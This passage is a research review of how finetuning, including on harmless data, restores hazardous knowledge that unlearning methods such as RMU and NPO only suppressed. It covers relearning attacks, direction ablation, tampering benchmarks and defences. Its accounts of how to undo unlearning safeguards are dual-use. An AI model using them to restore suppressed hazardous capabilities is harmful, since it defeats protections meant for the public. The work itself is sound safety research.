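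Fan and colleagues' results conflict with those of the GSM8K test on whether RMU or NPO is easier to undo, even though both used the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. Łucki and colleagues found RMU easier to undo, as in the GSM8K test, but their data were much closer to the forgotten material. There is not yet a reliable ranking of the two methods' resistance to unrelated finetuning.

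### Picking the right letter and knowing the answer

Fan and colleagues examined the models' scores for the four answer letters in the multiple-choice test. NPO had pushed all four down to similarly low values, while RMU had left them closer to the original model's scores and changed their order. When the four scores are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can change which letter scores highest.

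The rise after finetuning was still not an accident, because arbitrary changes would leave accuracy near 25% and the NPO model in the GSM8K test reached 49.3%. To pick the correct letter so often, the model must have kept some information about the answers. But both this model and the version with ILU still produced incoherent text when the researcher asked them to write. Their higher scores are evidence that knowledge survived, but not that anyone could get a usable answer.

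The researcher examined written answers in two checks. The larger one followed direction ablation rather than finetuning. Direction ablation compares the average activations of the original and unlearned models on forget-set text and removes the difference while the model runs. This raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9% without changing its weights. The researcher then sorted written answers into three kinds, both for questions on which the model had switched to the correct letter and for questions it had answered correctly throughout.

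| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Right letter, no support in the text | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU with ILU, recovered | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the recovered answers had sound reasoning. But the same models gave sound reasoning for only about 60% of the answers they had never lost, so the models' writing, rather than the recovery, accounts for much of the problem. The original Llama model contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 30 answers each, and at that size a result of 40% could reflect a true share anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

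The check after finetuning on mathematics showed a similar pattern, but it was smaller, the person judging the answers knew which model had written them, and the write-up gives no percentages. The 40% from direction ablation can't be applied to the 41-point rise after finetuning, because the two interventions change the model in different ways. It is unknown how much of that rise came from answers the model could explain.

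Fan and colleagues tested written answers more broadly, using a second model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. The original Llama model passed this test 70% of the time, the RMU model 16% and the NPO model 2%. Finetuning raised scores on both this test and multiple choice, and unrelated tasks had less effect than the forget set. So finetuning on unrelated data can restore some of a model's ability to write correct answers, though probably less than the strongest multiple-choice results suggest. Hu, Fu and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of test when they finetuned an RMU model on related text.

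Fluent answers don't prove that a model has recovered knowledge. Łucki and colleagues found strings of text that, when placed before a question, made the RMU model answer in coherent sentences again. Many of those answers were wrong and overconfident, but a grader who rewards fluency would count them as recovered knowledge.

### Return of knowledge or repair of the model

General repair of the model may account for the whole rise in the gradient difference result, and better grading of written answers would not solve that problem. The same doubt applies to the high recovery that Xu and colleagues got by finetuning a collapsed model on unrelated text.

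Subtracting the rise in MMLU from the rise in biology would be a crude correction, because one point on MMLU is not equivalent to one point on the biology test, and a damaged model may regain different subjects at different speeds. In the GSM8K test, the subtraction leaves 44.7 points for the RMU model and a negative number for gradient difference. A better comparison would be with a control model that never learned the hazardous material, damaged to the same degree and then finetuned on the same mathematics problems.

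Whether finetuning lifted a specific block or repaired the whole network matters a great deal for judging an unlearning method, because a method that lowers every score has not targeted specific knowledge. It matters less for judging the danger of the finetuned model, which is equally dangerous in either case if it can answer hazardous questions.

### How the answer differs between methods

Finetuning on neighbouring text and finetuning on mathematics have each undone most of RMU's unlearning, in different base models. In either case, more closely related data could not have restored much more, because the less related data had already restored 92%. Fan and colleagues found otherwise, so some RMU models may better resist finetuning on unrelated tasks.

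NPO falls in the middle, at 66% with general biology and 48% with mathematics, though the model finetuned on mathematics could not write coherently. RAd and RAb have the widest gap, from full recovery with neighbouring text to none with WikiText.

Models trained to decline questions seem to recover less from finetuning on distant data than on closely related data. IDK-AP recovered only 14% after finetuning on mathematics, whereas ten general biology questions restored 80% in the DPO copy of Zephyr-7B. This comparison is loose because the two models differ in how they were trained and how much they were damaged. Still, the pattern is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding on TOFU that refusal training is fragile.

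Low recovery from unrelated data is still a weaker finding than high recovery, because none of these experimenters tried very hard to make unrelated data work. Łucki et al., Fan et al. and Dang et al. each report a single learning rate for finetuning on unrelated data, whereas Deeb and Roger searched over several for related facts. None of the four studies trained for long on unrelated data with a similar search, and none compared related and unrelated data at the same number of updates over a range of learning rates. The 14% for IDK-AP and the null result for WikiText therefore show what happened under one set of conditions, and a more persistent attacker might recover more.

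None of these studies finetuned the same unlearned model on increasingly unrelated data, from general biology through computing text and WikiText to mathematics, and graded its written answers blind. That experiment would show how much recovery depends on the data's distance from the forgotten material and how much on the unlearning method. In the existing results, the two mostly vary together.

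## Why does unrelated training undo unlearning in some models and not in others?

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights only slightly, and often in directions that further training on other data reverses. This is the best available explanation for why some models regain forgotten knowledge from data that do not contain it. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough that researchers can retrain them from scratch without the forgotten images and use the retrained model as a control.

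### Recovery without any forgotten images

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They then had it unlearn 500 airplane photographs, a tenth of that class. Next, they finetuned it for ten epochs on the other 49,500 photographs (the retain set), mixed with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. They measured accuracy only on the forgotten photographs left out of finetuning.

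A network recognises a photograph of a typical airplane whether or not it has trained on that photograph, so a network retrained without the typical airplanes still labelled nearly all of them correctly. The same was true of airplanes picked at random, most of which are typical. In these cases there was almost nothing to forget or relearn. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical airplanes, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them.

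On the atypical airplanes, the retrained network scored just under 50%, and finetuning it on the retain set barely changed that score. Several unlearned networks also scored around 50% at first, but some of them reached nearly 100% after finetuning on the retain set alone. These included networks unlearned with SCRUB, with random relabelling (training on random labels for the forget set) and with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts activations much as RMU does. Since the retain set contains none of the forgotten pictures and barely helped the retrained network, the unlearned networks that recovered must still have held information about those pictures.

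Adding forgotten pictures to the finetuning data made little difference to these networks, because they had already regained almost all their accuracy without them. The control's accuracy rose slightly as Siddiqui and colleagues added more. When they repeated the experiment with 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, the control's accuracy stayed very low even with 100 forgotten pictures in the finetuning data, while many unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%.

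A common privacy test, the membership-inference attack, did not detect the problem. In this test, an attacker guesses from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given picture. The guesses were right 51.6% of the time for the SCRUB network and 52.2% for the control, where random guessing would give 50%.

But the retain set is not harmless data, because it includes 4,500 other airplanes and the network had already trained on every picture in it. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10's test photographs, which show the same ten classes but were new to the network. Recovery was somewhat weaker, especially when the training data included few or no forgotten pictures. Part of the difference may be due to the test set's size, since ten epochs on its 10,000 photographs would give the network about a fifth as many updates. They did not try pictures from outside the ten classes, so the experiment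 doesn't show that training on just any images would undo the unlearning.

### Distance and straight paths

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable networks had not moved far enough from the original. They measured this in two ways. The simpler is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of weights. If $w_0$ stands for the original weights and $w_u$ for the unlearned ones,

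$$\lVert w_u - w_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_{u,i} - w_{0,i})^2}.$$

The other measure, linear mode connectivity, concerns the networks that lie between the two. Mixing the weights in different proportions gives a straight path,

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_0 + \alpha\, w_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and the loss barrier is the most that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends:

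$$B = \max_{\alpha}\big[L(w(\alpha)) - (1-\alpha)L(w_0) - \alpha L(w_u)\big].$$

If $B$ is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected, and every mixture of them works about as well as they do. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy instead of loss along the path, so a barrier appears as a dip in accuracy.

The SCRUB network was close to the original, with no barrier between them. A clear barrier separated the retrained control from the original, even though both started from the same random weights. Two older methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set produced networks that were farther from the original than SCRUB's, were also separated from it by a barrier, and resisted relearning better.

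The lack of a barrier is not very surprising. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that straight low-loss paths are common between networks that share the early part of their training. An unlearned model shares all of the original's training, and light finetuning of any kind would probably leave the two models connected.

How far the weights moved predicted resistance better than the size of the barrier did. The evidence comes from one of three defences that Siddiqui and colleagues built to test their explanation. That defence created a large barrier without moving the weights very far.

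### Moving the weights on purpose

The three defences were:

- **Weight distortion** adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the retain set.
- **Distance regularisation** trains on the retain set while rewarding the network for moving away from its original weights.
- **Connectivity-based finetuning** trains on the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, which builds a barrier.

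Weight distortion and distance regularisation resisted relearning much better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10. Connectivity-based finetuning did worse than both, despite the loss barrier it creates. However, Siddiqui and colleagues found that applying either connectivity-based finetuning or distance regularisation to a network already unlearned with SCRUB or circuit breakers made it substantially more resistant. TAR, a defence designed for language models, did not increase resistance in the same test.

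Weight distortion also worked quickly. After one epoch of repair, the network scored 43.5% on the forgotten pictures, and finetuning on the retain set raised this to 61.1%. With 100 epochs of repair, it scored 45.8% before finetuning and 58.6% after. The control stayed just below 50%, so some recovery remains unexplained even at 58.6%.

The most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. After the relearning attack, the network with 100 epochs of repair scored 89.6% on the test set. A network that had barely unlearned anything scored 93.7%, so the noise lowered accuracy by about four points.

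Results on Imagenette, a set of sharper photographs, were less clear. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten pictures at each stage, and test accuracy after finetuning on the retain set alone.

| Network | After unlearning | After the retain set | After the retain set and 10 forgotten pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 67.5% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 86.5% |
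| Weight distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Distance regularisation | 84.4% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |

SCRUB had forgotten little here, so the attack had little to recover. Distance regularisation seems to have behaved oddly, since accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell during the attack. Ten forgotten pictures added at most about two points for any network.

How well the defences worked also depended on the network and its settings. Distance regularisation was the most resistant method on ResNet-18 but became vulnerable on ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the smaller network's settings and suspect they were a poor fit for the larger one. Connectivity-based finetuning, however, resisted well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

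### Why other training leads back

Distance alone does not explain why finetuning should move the weights back towards their original values rather than in some new direction. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using networks so small that a researcher can find each piece of knowledge in the weights.

The networks have two layers and learn a logical formula made of several clauses. A clause might say that inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, and the network must detect whether any clause is true. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge. Kodama and colleagues had networks unlearn one or two clauses in three ways:

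1. Gradient ascent on examples of the clause.
2. Task vectors. They trained a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights.
3. Distillation, in which a new network with random starting weights learned to imitate the original on other data.

They then finetuned each network either on examples of the forgotten clause or only on examples of the other clauses. A clause counted as recovered once the network detected at least 80% of its examples. The clauses had separate inputs in some formulas and shared some inputs in others.

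| Unlearning method | Inputs | Recovered from the forgotten clause | Recovered from other clauses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Separate | 100% | 46% | 54 points |
| Gradient ascent | Shared | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| Task vectors | Separate | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| Task vectors | Shared | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Distillation | Separate | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
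| Distillation | Shared | 100% | 6% | 94 points |

The percentages are shares of networks that recovered within 60 epochs. Training on other clauses often restored the forgotten clause after gradient ascent or task vectors, which had left the weights pointing in almost exactly their original directions. It almost never did so in the distilled networks, which had developed quite different weights. This kind of recovery was more common when the clauses shared inputs, as one would expect if they rely on common features.

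In the first case, the test data contain the forgotten clause, so the scores in that column partly reflect new learning. The measure also counts only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to answer "yes" to everything would score higher too.

To see which way the weights moved, Kodama and colleagues compared the change during finetuning, $d_f$, with the change that unlearning had made, $d_0$. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

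$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}.$$

For the forgotten clause, the fraction averaged between 0.98 and 1.00 when the finetuning data came only from other clauses. Each comparison covered only four to eight weights, but random changes would have averaged only about 0.3 to 0.4. Finetuning on other clauses therefore moved these weights back toward their values before unlearning.

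A short calculation shows when this should happen. Let $\delta = w_u - w_0$ be the change made by unlearning, and suppose the original weights were also close to the best ones for the finetuning data $D$. Near those weights, the gradient of the loss on $D$ is roughly $H_D\,\delta$, where the matrix $H_D$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. After $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, what remains of the change is

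$$\delta_t \approx (I - \eta H_D)^t\, \delta.$$

The fraction of the change that remains along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. Finetuning quickly reverses the part of the change along steeply curved directions, because it raises the loss on $D$, but leaves the part along flat directions, which does not affect that loss.

The length of $\delta$ does not appear in that fraction, so in this approximation the direction of the change matters, and moving twice as far in the same direction would not slow recovery. Distance protects a model only if it is great enough for the approximation to fail, for instance by carrying the model over a barrier. The calculation may also explain why unseen test pictures worked less well than the retain set. The original network fitted its training pictures almost perfectly, so training on them again pulls the weights back towards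 it. Training on the test pictures, which it fitted less well, also pulls the weights elsewhere.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues looked for the easily reversed directions in a language model's activations instead of its weights. They ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components for the rest.

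They recorded the activations before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$), and measured how much of the change along each component $v_k$ relearning had reversed:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k \rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k \rangle}.$$

The angle brackets give the part of a change that lies along $v_k$. A ratio of 1 means that relearning reversed the change completely. Unlearning had mostly altered the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but much less of the change along minor ones. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers to right angles with their original values.

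Their theory gives an approximate formula for the ratio after $T_r$ steps of relearning, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ is a constant:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}.$$

This has the same form as the weight calculation, with variance in place of curvature. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

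Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) puts this into practice. Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts the average activation's direction and the largest components from the activations, so the loss can act only on what is left. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes widely shared directions from the weight updates. They tested both with Deeb and Roger's attack, training on T and measuring accuracy on V.

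| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

All scores except those in the first row were measured after relearning. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU by itself helped only a little on hazardous knowledge, and with RMU it lowered the cybersecurity score by less than a point. Adding MCU to CIR helped more, even when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well (32.6% on cybersecurity with MCU, 38.9% without). Adding sharpness-aware training to CIR instead lowered the cybersecurity score further, to 28.5%.

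A more direct test of the explanation was to subtract other components instead. Removing 32 mid-ranking components gave 36.9% on cybersecurity, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%. Neither improved much on CIR alone, whereas removing the dominant components did. However, the held-out tests have only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points may not replicate.

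Xiao and colleagues used only related data in these attacks, and their theory assumes that the finetuning data have the same dominant components as the forget set. They suggest that dominant components carry syntax and topic, which many texts share, while minor components carry details specific to one example. If so, harmless text should reverse changes to syntax as effectively as related text does, but it should not reverse changes to topic features. Finetuning on mathematics problems would then undo more of the unlearning in models where it had mainly changed syntax than in models where it had mainly changed topic features.

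### How far or which weights?

Later experiments on language models support the idea that starting weights matter, but give much less support to distance as a measure of safety. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and a control on English only. They then trained both the bilingual model and a new model with random weights to imitate the control until their outputs were almost identical to the control's.

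All three models now behaved alike, but when Lee and colleagues finetuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, while the new model learned about as slowly as the control. The same thing happened when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. So a model can behave as if it had never learned a skill while its weights still make that skill easy to relearn. Xu and colleagues similarly argue, from their own measurements, that a small change near a model's output can ruin its scores while leaving the underlying features intact.

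Lee and colleagues finetuned only on the forgotten material, so their experiment does not cover unrelated data. Chen and colleagues came closer by testing Siddiqui and colleagues' two measures on TOFU. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B after it unlearned 20 invented authors. It uses the same 0-to-1 score for completing forgotten answers as their tests on the 1B model.

| Model | Distance from original | After unlearning | After the retained authors | After the retained and forgotten authors |
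|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.3 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 |
| Gradient difference | 1.3 | 0.107 | 0.397 | 0.632 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0 | 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.581 |
| NPO | 2.6 | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 3.1 | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.810 |
| Selective pruning | 191.8 | 0.217 | 0.341 | 0.507 |

Siddiqui and colleagues' main finding clearly carries over to gradient difference and gradient ascent. Finetuning on the retained authors brought back forgotten answers in those models and taught the control nothing. Although gradient ascent had badly damaged the model, repair of its general abilities cannot explain the recovery either, because an undamaged model never trained on the forgotten authors scores only 0.064.

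Distance generalizes less well as a predictor of relearning. The control is more than 30 times closer to the original than the pruned model is, yet it relearned far less. Selective pruning, which deletes parts of the network that matter more for the forget set, moved the weights a long way without making the model safe from relearning. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between distance and relearning was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning. The barrier was even less informative, since it was zero in all 42 models made with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or Chen and colleagues' own pruning method.

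Those correlations come from finetuning on the forgotten and retained authors together, which is the strongest attack. Finetuning on retained authors alone is closer to harmless finetuning, and there the two unpruned models farthest from the original, NPO and RMU, recovered hardly anything. Distance from the original may therefore help predict resistance to less related data, even if it is a poor predictor of resistance to related data. This is only a possibility, because there are so few models and a pruned model does not fit the pattern.

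Chen and colleagues found that they could predict relearning better from which weights unlearning had changed. For each weight, they compared how strongly the forget set and the retain set activate its input. They then scored each unlearned model by whether unlearning had mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget set. This score had a correlation of −0.78 with relearning, and −0.74 without the models made with their own pruning method, which uses the same principle. In that smaller group, the correlation between distance and relearning fell to −0.10.

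They also showed that a model's weights can change a lot without the model forgetting. Random noise moved Qwen2.5-14B about as far from its original weights as their pruning method did, but its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions only fell from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model looked robust because there was almost nothing for an attack to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues' weight distortion method added larger noise and then repaired the networks, and that combination did make image networks forget.

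*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) adds that two models with the same outputs and the same information in their weights can relearn at different speeds, so removing information does not guarantee slow relearning, or vice versa.

### What the explanations predict about the gap

Taken together, these explanations predict three patterns, depending on what unlearning did to the weights.

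| Change made by unlearning | Harmless finetuning | Related-data finetuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to features that most data use | Restores much | Restores much | Small |
| Change to features that only the forgotten subject uses | Restores little | Restores much | Large |
| New weights with no trace of the knowledge | Restores nothing | Restores nothing beyond what the data teach | Only fresh teaching |

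The RMU model that recovered 92% after training on school mathematics fits the first pattern. Chen and colleagues' RMU model fits the second, because it barely changed after training on retained authors but recovered strongly once the training included the forgotten authors. RMU can therefore produce either pattern in different models.

The weight calculation also implies that finetuning can reverse a change only if the change made the model worse on the finetuning data, since otherwise there is no error to correct. Some unlearning methods train on a retain set to prevent this damage. That would explain why finetuning on WikiText restored nothing in Dang and colleagues' models, which had already been trained on it as their retain set.

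The image experiments seem to contradict this, because SCRUB also trains on the retain set during unlearning, and finetuning on that same set restored almost everything. The protection may never be perfect, and the leftover error may matter more when the retain and forget sets share many features. Other airplanes have far more in common with the forgotten airplanes than encyclopedia articles have with hazardous biology. Neither study measured the curvature of the loss, so this explanation is a guess.

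The image results also may not apply to hazardous knowledge. An image model memorises an atypical photograph from a single example, whereas a language model learns a fact about a virus from many documents. Storing weights with less precision can also bring back forgotten text in language models, but it had no such effect in Siddiqui and colleagues' image networks. They suggest that a language model has so many weights that unlearning changes each one very little, which would make the unlearning easier to reverse.

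Chen and colleagues' results on hazardous cybersecurity questions do show the same kind of recovery. Zephyr-7B scored 44.6% before unlearning and 27.0% after RMU, and one epoch of finetuning on the retain set raised its score to 42.4%, recovering 88% of the loss. Qwen2.5-14B recovered 70% of its loss in the same test, although RMU had lowered its score by only about ten points. With three gradient-based methods, Zephyr scored at chance both before and after the finetuning, but these methods had also reduced its general knowledge scores to chance.

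## What does the gap tell someone deciding whether a model is safe to release?

A developer can use the gap between related-data and harmless recovery mainly to judge who could undo the unlearning. If the gap is wide, people need data close to the forgotten material to undo it. If the gap is narrow, the developer learns little from it without knowing how large the two recoveries are. How much each recovery matters depends on who is likely to finetune the model and whether the developer publishes its weights.

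### Four people who might finetune the model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for ordinary work. With an unlearned model, the data each person can use also matters.

A developer who adapts an open-weight model to sort customer emails is doing harmless finetuning. They have no use for recovered knowledge of pathogens and probably never test for it, but everyone who uses the finished product can access it. Ordinary work can also involve data related to the unlearned knowledge. A vaccine company would finetune on biomedical text, and finetuning on ten general biology papers restored 92% of what one RMU model had lost. Without intending any harm, the company could undo the unlearning almost as well as someone who wanted to misuse the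 model.

If a finetuning service has an effective screen for uploads, its customers are limited to harmless finetuning. A dishonest customer can still recover whatever unlearned knowledge harmless data can restore, and may recover more if the screen misses something.

A misuser who has only public text on the topic can download an open-weight model and do related-data finetuning. They can already read the text, so what the model learns from it adds little. They gain mainly from knowledge that was still in the weights and isn't in the text. To estimate that gain, the developer needs to take the unlearned model's improvement after finetuning and subtract the improvement of a control model finetuned on the same text.

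The best-equipped attacker already has part of the hazardous material and wants the rest. Deeb and Roger's test, which trains a model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others, approximates this attack fairly closely. Someone with enough material can also teach a model things it never knew, which even perfect removal would not prevent. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that users can finetune a forbidden capability into a released model even after unlearning.

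### Reading the two recoveries together

| | Low recovery from related data | High recovery from related data |
|---|---|---|
| **Low recovery from harmless data** | Possibly removed, if the attacks were strong | Either suppressed or taught afresh, and only a control model can tell |
| **High recovery from harmless data** | Suppressed, and the related-data attack probably went wrong | Suppressed, and honest users may undo it by accident |

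High recovery after finetuning on harmless data is the easiest result to interpret. Unless scores rose because finetuning repaired the model's general abilities, the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning. Someone finetuning the model can also restore that knowledge unintentionally.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They finetuned each model on WikiText and, with the same settings, on hazardous biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they finetuned on WikiText, even though such text had restored nothing in Dang and colleagues' models. They also tested models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. These models are close to controls, and their scores on hazardous biology did not rise after finetuning on WikiText.

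It would be odd for finetuning on harmless data to restore much of the unlearned knowledge and finetuning on related data to restore little. The most likely causes are a poor learning rate or damage to the model during the related-data run, which may have happened to Dang and colleagues' truthfulness model. Whatever the cause, the recovery from harmless data would show that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

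A model that recovers little after finetuning on harmless data may still contain the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. Some models recovered little after finetuning on WikiText but recovered fully after finetuning on related data. High recovery from related data doesn't prove that the knowledge was only suppressed, because a control model might do as well after the same finetuning. If the control improves much less, the published weights would give a misuser knowledge that the finetuning data do not contain.

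When both recoveries are low, the strength of the conclusion depends on the strength of the attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six attacks on its weights or activations. The most effective attack recovered between 70% and 102% of the lost accuracy on hazardous biology for seven of the methods. For TAR, the eighth, it recovered only 19%. But TAR had also left the model barely able to hold a conversation, reducing its score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12.

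Proud and Fram (2026), who work at the open-weight model developer Reflection, show in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* how to check whether a failed attack is informative. In one experiment, their attack on facts about film directors restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had suppressed. They did not use it to judge a more targeted method because its failure would have been uninformative.

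In another experiment, models edited with a method called PISCES resisted recovery. To see whether these models could still learn, Proud and Fram taught them eight invented facts. They learned five, compared with six for the original model. But several models given the same kind of edit on randomly chosen features also resisted recovery, so the low recovery did not show that PISCES had found and removed the right knowledge.

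### When rounding hides recovery

Low recovery can also result from the way a tester stores the weights. Developers often finetune a model in a precise 32-bit number format and release it in a 16-bit format called bf16. Saving the model in bf16 rounds every weight. If the weight was $w_0$ before finetuning, a change $\Delta w$ disappears when

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8},$$

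which is roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size. Gentle finetuning makes many changes smaller than that.

Proud and Fram had Qwen3-8B unlearn the programming language Perl, then finetuned it on eight Perl examples. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, running the finetuned model in 16-bit format erased 82% of the recovery measured in 32-bit format. At rates of $10^{-5}$ and above, almost all of the recovery survived. An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate and tested the 16-bit copy would have thought the model much safer than it was. Rounding to 16 bits is no defence, since an attacker can raise the learning rate or keep the weights in 32 bits.

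### Is the related-data test enough?

One could argue that a developer needs only the related-data test. A release is as safe as its most capable attacker allows, and anyone can find public text about viruses or computer security. Proud and Fram's criterion for a safe edit fits this view. In simplified form, a model with weights $\theta$ passes if

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(a(\theta)\big) \le \tau.$$

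Here $a$ is any attack within a budget $B$, $f$ is any way of asking the questions, $M_f$ is the score on the forgotten capability after the attack, and $\tau$ is the highest score the developer will accept. A second condition limits the damage to other abilities. The result depends only on the worst attack, which is usually finetuning on related data.

It is less certain how easy suitable data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues think the data could be a serious obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, however, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call it unclear whether data can be a meaningful bottleneck. They note that even thousands of finetuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

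How hard data is to get matters most when a model has to learn the knowledge from scratch. Restoring suppressed knowledge takes far less data. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 finetuning steps, and Hu, Fu and colleagues needed only a small collection of public articles and general background. For a model that still holds the knowledge, the argument that related text is easy to get seems right.

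A model that passes the related-data test can still fail the harmless-finetuning test, as Fan and colleagues' comparison of methods showed. Che and colleagues found a similar separation when they compared how well each attack worked across their unlearned models. The pattern for finetuning on WikiText was closer to the pattern for simple prompt attacks than to the one for finetuning on biology papers. WikiText was also the retain set for these models, which may explain part of the difference.

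The worst-case criterion also doesn't account for how many people carry out each attack. Suppose 10,000 people finetune a model for ordinary work, and this restores the forgotten knowledge in 1% of cases. Then 100 people would unknowingly have a copy that can answer hazardous questions. If five misusers finetuned the model on related text, they would add at most five more copies. An accidental copy does harm only if someone finds it and asks it hazardous questions, but that person needs no data or finetuning skill.

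These numbers are invented, but popular models do have very many users. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had over 3 million downloads a month. Nobody can recall those copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". It also cites evidence that well-meaning users can weaken safety systems by accident. Accidental reversal is therefore a separate risk, and a developer can measure it only by finetuning the model on harmless data and testing the result.

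Deeb and Roger concede that a model may be safe even if the unlearned information hasn't been removed from it. For regular use, they suggest prompting the model to see how often it reveals the information unintentionally. For deliberate relearning, they suggest measuring how much finetuning it takes to recover the information. Their own test is stricter, since it checks whether the information has been removed.

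A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably accept unlearning that doesn't fully remove the knowledge, particularly if it repeats the unlearning after each customer's finetuning. A developer who publishes the weights can't repeat it after others finetune the model. Even then, Proud and Fram don't ask for absolute protection, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. They aim to make recovery as difficult as possible. By that standard, if finetuning on easily obtained related text restores much of the knowledge, that is enough to reject unlearning as the main safeguard of an open-weight model, even if harmless data restores little. Low recovery from harmless data would still mean that fewer users restore the knowledge by accident.

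### How TamperBench scores the two kinds of finetuning

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks and scored benign and malicious finetuning separately. The benign attacks train on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, either by adjusting all the weights or by using LoRA. Most of the malicious attacks train on 1,350 examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

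For each combination of model and finetuning attack, they tried 40 settings, varying things such as the learning rate and number of steps. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models looked dangerous but had lost much of their ability. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

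A grading model then scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. CRL, the defence in the second row, extends circuit breaking.

| Model | Average after benign finetuning | Average after malicious attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

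CRL made the model somewhat safer for honest users to adapt but did nothing to stop misusers, so the gap between the benign and malicious scores grew. A developer would need to report both scores to show this, because CRL would look useless from the malicious score alone and like general progress on safety from the benign score alone. Every model in the study, with or without a defence, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack.

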